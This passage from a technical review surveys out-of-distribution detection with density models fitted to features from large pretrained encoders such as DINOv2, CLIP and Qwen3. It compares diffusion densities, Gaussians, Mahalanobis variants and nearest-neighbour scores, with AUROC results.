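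In their example, the training data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and the OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that correctly centres its Gaussian on 0 detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.86. A model that centres its Gaussian very far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they are and reaches 0.92, even though it fits the training data much worse. It does better only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If the OOD data were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86. A better density model is therefore not always a better detector, but the correct density is a reasonable choice when we don't know where OOD inputs will fall.

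Their experiments on real images support the same conclusion. Among flows of different sizes trained on CelebA portraits, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as the likelihood of the portraits improved. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. It could accurately denoise pictures of patterns it hadn't trained on, much as ordinary autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images.

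Another of their examples supports using representations. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds, with all breeds of a species equally common. A model that captures the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat, although dogs are ordinary inputs for someone who wants to detect other species. A density on features that record only the species would suit that purpose better than a more detailed one, provided those features also distinguish other animals from cats and dogs.

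### How far the criticism reaches

Much of this applies to every detector, because Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can beat guessing for all possible OOD distributions. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but that probability also depends on the unknown OOD data. They tested the most direct version, a classifier with an additional class for everything else. The ordinary classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples for the additional class were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to the ordinary classes.

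A score can also be useful without measuring exactly whether an input is OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, DDU ranks a house number as more unusual than a CIFAR-10 image 98% of the time, without using any examples of house numbers. The criticism is most serious for OOD inputs that resemble a training class in every respect the classifier had to learn, and the density does not show which inputs these are.

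The dog example also depends on how little the classifier had to learn. Adding dogs, foxes and wolves to the training classes would make the network learn differences between furry animals, and some of those would help it detect an animal that was not in the training data. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend extensive pre-training on many classes when using a classifier as a detector, but they found that it did not remove either kind of error.

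## Densities on the features of large pretrained encoders

A classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks does not have to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. An encoder trained on millions of varied images has to represent many more such differences, and anyone can download one. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups returned to Bishop's rule using such encoders. They left the encoder unchanged and fitted a density to the features of the in-distribution data.

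### A diffusion model of ImageNet features

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, train a diffusion model on the features of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To find the density of a new feature vector z(0), they follow a differential equation that moves it smoothly to a point z(1) in Gaussian noise:

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

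Here p₁ is the density of the noise and f is the velocity of the moving point. The divergence ∇·f is the rate at which the flow expands volume around that point.

Suppose there is only one feature, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the flow stretches it to a standard deviation of 1. The point 0.5 then moves to 1, where the log density of the noise is −1.42. The flow has doubled all lengths, so the integral is log 2, or 0.69. The sum is −0.73, which is the correct log density at 0.5.

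With 768 features, the divergence is a sum of 768 derivatives, which is slow to compute exactly, so Ding and colleagues estimate it with random vectors. Their method takes little compute for a diffusion model. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model scores 1,500 feature vectors per second.

The table shows the average AUROC over four OOD sets: OpenImage-O (varied photographs), Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the 50th-closest training image in feature space. The residual score is the length of the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training data, much like the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder.

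| Encoder | How it learned | Diffusion density | Nearest neighbours | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | filling in hidden parts of images | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | matching different views of one image | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| DINOv2 | a later version of DINO, with more data | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |
| ViT | classifying labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| ResNet-50d | classifying labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.867 |

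For each of the first three encoders, the three detectors' scores differ by less than 0.03. Replacing MAE with DINOv2 raises the AUROC of the diffusion density by 0.294. The choice of encoder therefore matters about ten times as much here as the choice of detector.

MAE and DINO share an architecture, a number of features (768) and a set of training images but differ in training objective, so comparing them is an especially clean test of the objective's effect. MAE, a masked autoencoder, is trained to rebuild missing pixels, so its features need to record colours and textures. DINO is trained to produce similar features for different crops of the same photograph, which favours features that keep the subject and drop such details. MAE's results on individual datasets fit this account. Its density detected Textures with an AUROC of 0.891 but scored only 0.414 on iNaturalist, where the unfamiliar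 images are ordinary nature photographs of new species. This resembles the failure of densities on pixels, although results from one masked autoencoder don't show that all of them would fail this way.

The diffusion model clearly beat both simpler methods on the supervised ViT (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). When Ding and colleagues also gave the diffusion model the classifier's predicted labels, its average rose from 0.952 to 0.964, slightly above the Mahalanobis distance's 0.960. But nearest neighbours beat the label-free diffusion model on all five of the other supervised encoders they tested. The largest gaps were on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50d.

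Ding and colleagues suggest that the 2,048 or more features of these networks may require a larger density model. They also note that the features are skewed, since the units that produce them never output negative values. This could cause further trouble, because a feature that is exactly zero for many images puts part of the data on a thin surface, where a density model can raise its likelihood without learning how the data are distributed.

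They also trained many diffusion models with different settings on DINOv2 features, and those with a better likelihood on held-out ImageNet images were better detectors. Zhang and colleagues had found that generative models with a better likelihood are sometimes worse detectors. The new result covers only one encoder, and some of the variation came from models with few layers or little training. It is good evidence that a badly fitted density detects badly, but weaker evidence that a further gain in likelihood would help.

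### The same idea with a smaller encoder

Järve and colleagues use a much smaller encoder, a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the in-distribution images. They take their tests from OpenOOD, a standard collection of datasets and detectors that separates near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for near-OOD images first and far-OOD second.

| Training set | Diffusion density | Gaussian, features independent | Kernel density | Nearest neighbours |
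|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873, 0.917 | 0.692, 0.754 | 0.596, 0.608 | 0.906, 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762, 0.794 | 0.705, 0.672 | 0.553, 0.553 | 0.802, 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.522, 0.638 | 0.709, 0.772 | 0.507, 0.508 | 0.816, 0.932 |

In this experiment, the results depend heavily on the choice of density model. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion density comes close to the leading detectors, while the kernel density is not much better than guessing on the same features. The features do contain the necessary information, since nearest-neighbour detection works on them. A kernel estimate with a very small bandwidth, computed in logarithms, would rank inputs almost exactly by distance to their nearest neighbour, so the poor result is probably due to the bandwidth or the arithmetic.

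The diffusion density performs very poorly on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, where even a Gaussian that ignores correlations does better. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or needed more training. That is plausible, because Ding and colleagues successfully used the same kind of density on all 1,000 classes with other encoders.

Detection between the two CIFAR datasets also depends on which one the density is fitted to. A density fitted to CIFAR-10 features detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.869, but one fitted to CIFAR-100 features detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.731. In the second case, the log densities of CIFAR-100 test images had shifted away from those of the training images, which Järve and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. The datasets' content probably contributes too, since CIFAR-100 is more varied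 and includes buses and pickup trucks, which resemble many of the vehicles in CIFAR-10.

### One Gaussian against a local statistic

If a pretrained encoder's features already separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs well, a very simple density might be enough. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests this on 59 encoder-task pairs, 51 in vision and eight in language. Its simple detector fits one Gaussian to all the in-distribution features, without class labels, and adds 0.0001 to every variance so that none is zero.

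The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the density only around the input. A small diffusion model estimates s(z), the slope of the log density at the feature vector z, after a little smoothing with noise. The detector then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr ∇s(z)

The denominator κ measures how sharply the log density curves downwards. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the slope is −z and κ is d, so T is ‖z‖²/d. Typical samples have a T close to 1, while the centre has a T of 0. T need not be near 1 for real features, so ReSCOPED fits a kernel density to the values of T on the training data and flags inputs whose T is unusual. This is a typicality test, and the kernel density is easy to fit because T is a single number.

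The table gives the AUROC on two groups of tests. The first group uses three sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, as encoders. The in-distribution images come from ImageNet-200, and the out-of-distribution images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets designed to be difficult. The second group uses Qwen3 language models as encoders, and the detector must distinguish film-review sentences from other kinds of text.

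| Encoder | Task | Single Gaussian | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | near-OOD images | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3, base | near-OOD images | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3, large | near-OOD images | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | film reviews | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | film reviews | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | film reviews | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On the near-OOD images, the gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005, and the higher-scoring detector changes along the way. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders grow. These two groups of tests support that conclusion, but the gap did not shrink everywhere. On the easier image datasets, the average gap was only 0.002 with the small encoder, so it had almost no room to shrink. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant,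 the two detectors were also level from the start, scoring 0.856 with the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.90 with the largest. Three sizes per family also give few points for inferring a trend, and two detectors with equal AUROCs may still miss different inputs.

With the large DINOv3 encoder, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 when the density was fitted to CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the harder direction. It used no class labels and did not adjust the encoder. It reached 0.969 in the opposite direction, so the gap between directions is much smaller than with ResNet-18. Fort and colleagues had argued that such near-OOD tests require fine-tuning on labelled data, but Barkley and colleagues come close to the fine-tuned results without it.

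A larger encoder does not improve every result. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the single Gaussian's AUROC on house numbers fell slightly, from 0.997 to 0.983, as the DINOv3 encoder got larger. On the film reviews, the Gaussian had a higher AUROC with BERT (0.965) than with any Qwen3 model, although BERT is a much older and smaller language model than the largest Qwen3.

For the language tests, Barkley and colleagues average the model's internal activations over all the words of the text. The model computes these activations while processing a request, before it generates a reply, so a detector could reject an unsuitable request at that stage. ReSCOPED adds only about 5.4 milliseconds with the 4-billion-parameter model. Scores computed from only the first few words are unstable because the average covers too little text.

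### The length of a feature vector

A Gaussian can fit the features of one encoder well and those of another badly. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes this partly to the length of the feature vectors. Nearly all samples from a 1,024-dimensional standard Gaussian have a length close to 32. But the feature vectors of SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier, also have 1,024 dimensions, and their lengths vary far more than the fitted Gaussians predict, both between and within classes.

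Images with short feature vectors therefore get small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they are in-distribution. Black or single-colour images often have short vectors because they produce weak activations, so the detector accepts them as in-distribution. Glow gave its highest densities to the same kinds of image.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the Mahalanobis distance missed 58.2% of NINCO images with SwinV2-B. It missed 31.3% with an older vision transformer, which classifies ImageNet slightly less accurately but has nearly Gaussian features. Müller and Hein propose dividing each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians, and they report that this consistently improves detection across 44 ImageNet models. It also discards the length, so that (6, 8) and (0.06, 0.08), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8). An unfamiliar input that differed from familiar ones only in length could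 then no longer be distinguished from them.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) makes the correction adjustable by dividing z by ‖z‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, β = 0.5 shrinks a vector of length 100 to length 10, and β = 1 gives every vector length 1. Over twelve encoders and five OOD sets, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed an average of 37.2% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Full normalisation (β = 1) reduced this to 36.0%, and choosing β for each encoder from in-distribution data alone reduced it to 35.3%.

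The differences between encoders are much larger. With the ordinary distance, the share of missed images ranges from 25.3% to 45.7%. Full normalisation also worsened detection for some encoders, raising the share of missed images from 35.7% to 38.7% for one vision transformer.

Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the in-distribution features that predicts these differences. They multiplied the local intrinsic dimension by the steepness of the within-class spectrum. A spectrum is the list of variances along the principal directions, from largest to smallest, and it is steep if the variances fall quickly. Across encoders, a low product was associated with good detection. The relationship is less simple within one encoder, because their rule for choosing β often picks the value at which the product is highest.

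### Why hundreds of dimensions can be enough

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 input dimensions. An encoder with 768 features reduces that number by a factor of 196, and one with 2,560 features, the most in Ding and colleagues' tests, reduces it by a factor of 59. Even 768 dimensions are too many for a general density estimator. By the formula for a kernel estimate, matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension would take about 10³⁰⁹ points in 768 dimensions, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images.

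Estimating the density takes far fewer images if the data's intrinsic dimension is low. Pope and colleagues estimate that ImageNet photographs lie on a surface with 26 to 43 dimensions. If so, a smooth encoder cannot add dimensions to that surface. But even 26 dimensions would require about 10¹² images. The detectors in this section succeed because they do not attempt such a general density estimate.

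A single Gaussian needs only a mean and a covariance matrix. If the features were Gaussian, ImageNet's training images would be enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within about 5% for 768 features and 9% for 2,560. Pooling the images also avoids the singular matrices that result from estimating a separate covariance for each class of 500 images. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the densities will be wrong, but they can still be used for detection if they rank inputs usefully.

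The spectrum matters because most of the variation may lie in a few directions. One measure of how many is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances. If all 768 variances are equal, the measure is 768. If each variance is 5% smaller than the one before, it is about 39, and the variances beyond about the 180th direction are less than 0.0001 of the largest.

Low-variance directions can still be useful for detection. Janiak and colleagues found that these directions alone gave the best detection for one vision transformer, while the few highest-variance directions were enough for other encoders. A steep spectrum can still be a problem, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which magnifies small estimation errors where the variance is lowest.

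Having many dimensions can even help, depending on how the unfamiliar inputs differ. With 768 independent Gaussian features of standard deviation 1, the distance has an AUROC of only 0.56 if unfamiliar inputs are shifted by 3 in one direction, as in the earlier calculation about irrelevant features. If they are shifted by 0.3 in every direction, the AUROC is 0.88. If they are not shifted but have a standard deviation 10% larger in every direction, it is above 0.99, because the small differences add up faster than the random variation.

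If the unfamiliar features spread 10% *less* widely than the familiar ones, the result of the last calculation reverses, as it did for the low-contrast static, and the AUROC is close to 0. A good encoder therefore has to place unfamiliar inputs further out than familiar ones, as well as reduce the number of dimensions. No property of the density model can guarantee that placement.

### What one encoder misses

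An encoder that helps detect one kind of unfamiliar image may be poor at detecting another. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) fits diffusion densities to CIFAR-10 features from CLIP (which learned to match images with captions), DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. The tests include SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10C, which consists of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

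| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three combined | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| DINOv2 nearest neighbours | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

DINOv2 features separate the subjects of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 well, but a diffusion density fitted to them barely distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones. Bhuyan attributes this to training that made the features insensitive to corruption, but that is only part of the explanation. Nearest neighbours reach 0.867 on the same features (last row), so the features do retain signs of corruption that the diffusion density fails to use. The choice of density model can therefore matter a great deal even with a strong encoder.

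To combine the encoders, Bhuyan converts each log density into the share of held-out in-distribution images with a lower log density, then takes the smallest share. Each encoder contributes two densities, one on raw and one on standardised features, which the method first combines in the same way. If an image's shares are 40%, 62% and 0.3% under the three encoders, the combined score is 0.3%, so a low share under one encoder is enough to mark the image as unusual. Removing any encoder lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.13 on the test where that encoder does best. Without CLIP, for example, the AUROC on SVHN falls from 0.951 to 0.829.

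Bhuyan proves that, at any threshold, flagging inputs by their smallest share catches at least as many OOD inputs as the best single encoder does. This guarantee is limited because the combination also raises more false alarms. If the three shares were independent and each encoder flagged 5% of familiar images, the combination would flag about 14%. To bring that back to 5%, each encoder's threshold has to fall to about 1.7%, which reduces detections. This is why the combination does worse on SVHN than CLIP does alone.

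The combination can also do worse than methods that work on pixels. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it scored 0.806 on SVHN, whereas Bhuyan cites 0.945 for Kamkari and colleagues' two-threshold method.

The case for using several representations does not depend on this rule. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a few black pixels may hardly change an encoder's features although they are an obvious anomaly in the input. They also extend a proof by Zhang and colleagues to show that, for almost any single-number score, there are different OOD distributions that produce exactly the same scores as each other and as the training data. Bhuyan's smallest share is a single number, so the proof covers it. Keeping the shares separate would preserve more information, such as whether an image has a new subject or is merely blurred.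 That distinction matters if the classifier can still handle the blurred image.

### Images the encoder has already trained on

One objection to these results is that the encoders may have trained on the kinds of image that the tests treat as unfamiliar. The supervised ViT in Ding and colleagues' comparison trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied ImageNet-O's images. It may have learned from the labels to separate the subjects of those images from the 1,000 familiar classes. The density on its features reached 0.914 on ImageNet-O, compared with 0.798 for DINO, which trained only on the 1,000 classes. DINOv2 trained on 142 million images, which very likely include some like the photographs in the OOD sets.

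Overlap cannot fully explain these results, because DINO still averaged 0.872 without training on the larger collections. DINO also scored 0.234 higher than MAE, which was trained on the same images. DINOv2's further gain of 0.060 over DINO could be partly due to overlap, but the training method also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

Ding and colleagues fitted densities to medical images of tissue without tumours and treated images with tumours as OOD. The AUROC was only 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on everyday photographs, and 0.894 with Uni, which was trained on microscope images of tissue. Even with Uni, the detector missed 45% of the tumour images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The choice of detector made little difference with either encoder. With a third encoder, also trained on tissue, the diffusion density scored 0.815 and nearest neighbours 0.853.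 That encoder's training data included The Cancer Genome Atlas, so it certainly contained images of tumours.

The test is still valid, because tumours were absent from the data that defined "normal" and a user would want to detect them. In these experiments, "out of distribution" means outside the data used to fit the density, whatever the encoder trained on earlier. This definition is sensible for someone who trains a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder. The classifier has learned only from the task's own data, so an image of a new class is a problem for it even if the encoder represents that class well. A virtual assistant may likewise need to reject a request about a service it does not offer, even though its underlying language model has processed thousands of similar sentences.

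Detection is harder to predict when the inputs are also new to the encoder. A broadly trained encoder has often learned to keep the features that distinguish a test image, but it has had no chance to learn them for, say, images from a new type of microscope. It may map those images far from the familiar features or right among them, and a high AUROC on photographs of subjects it already represents well does little to indicate which.
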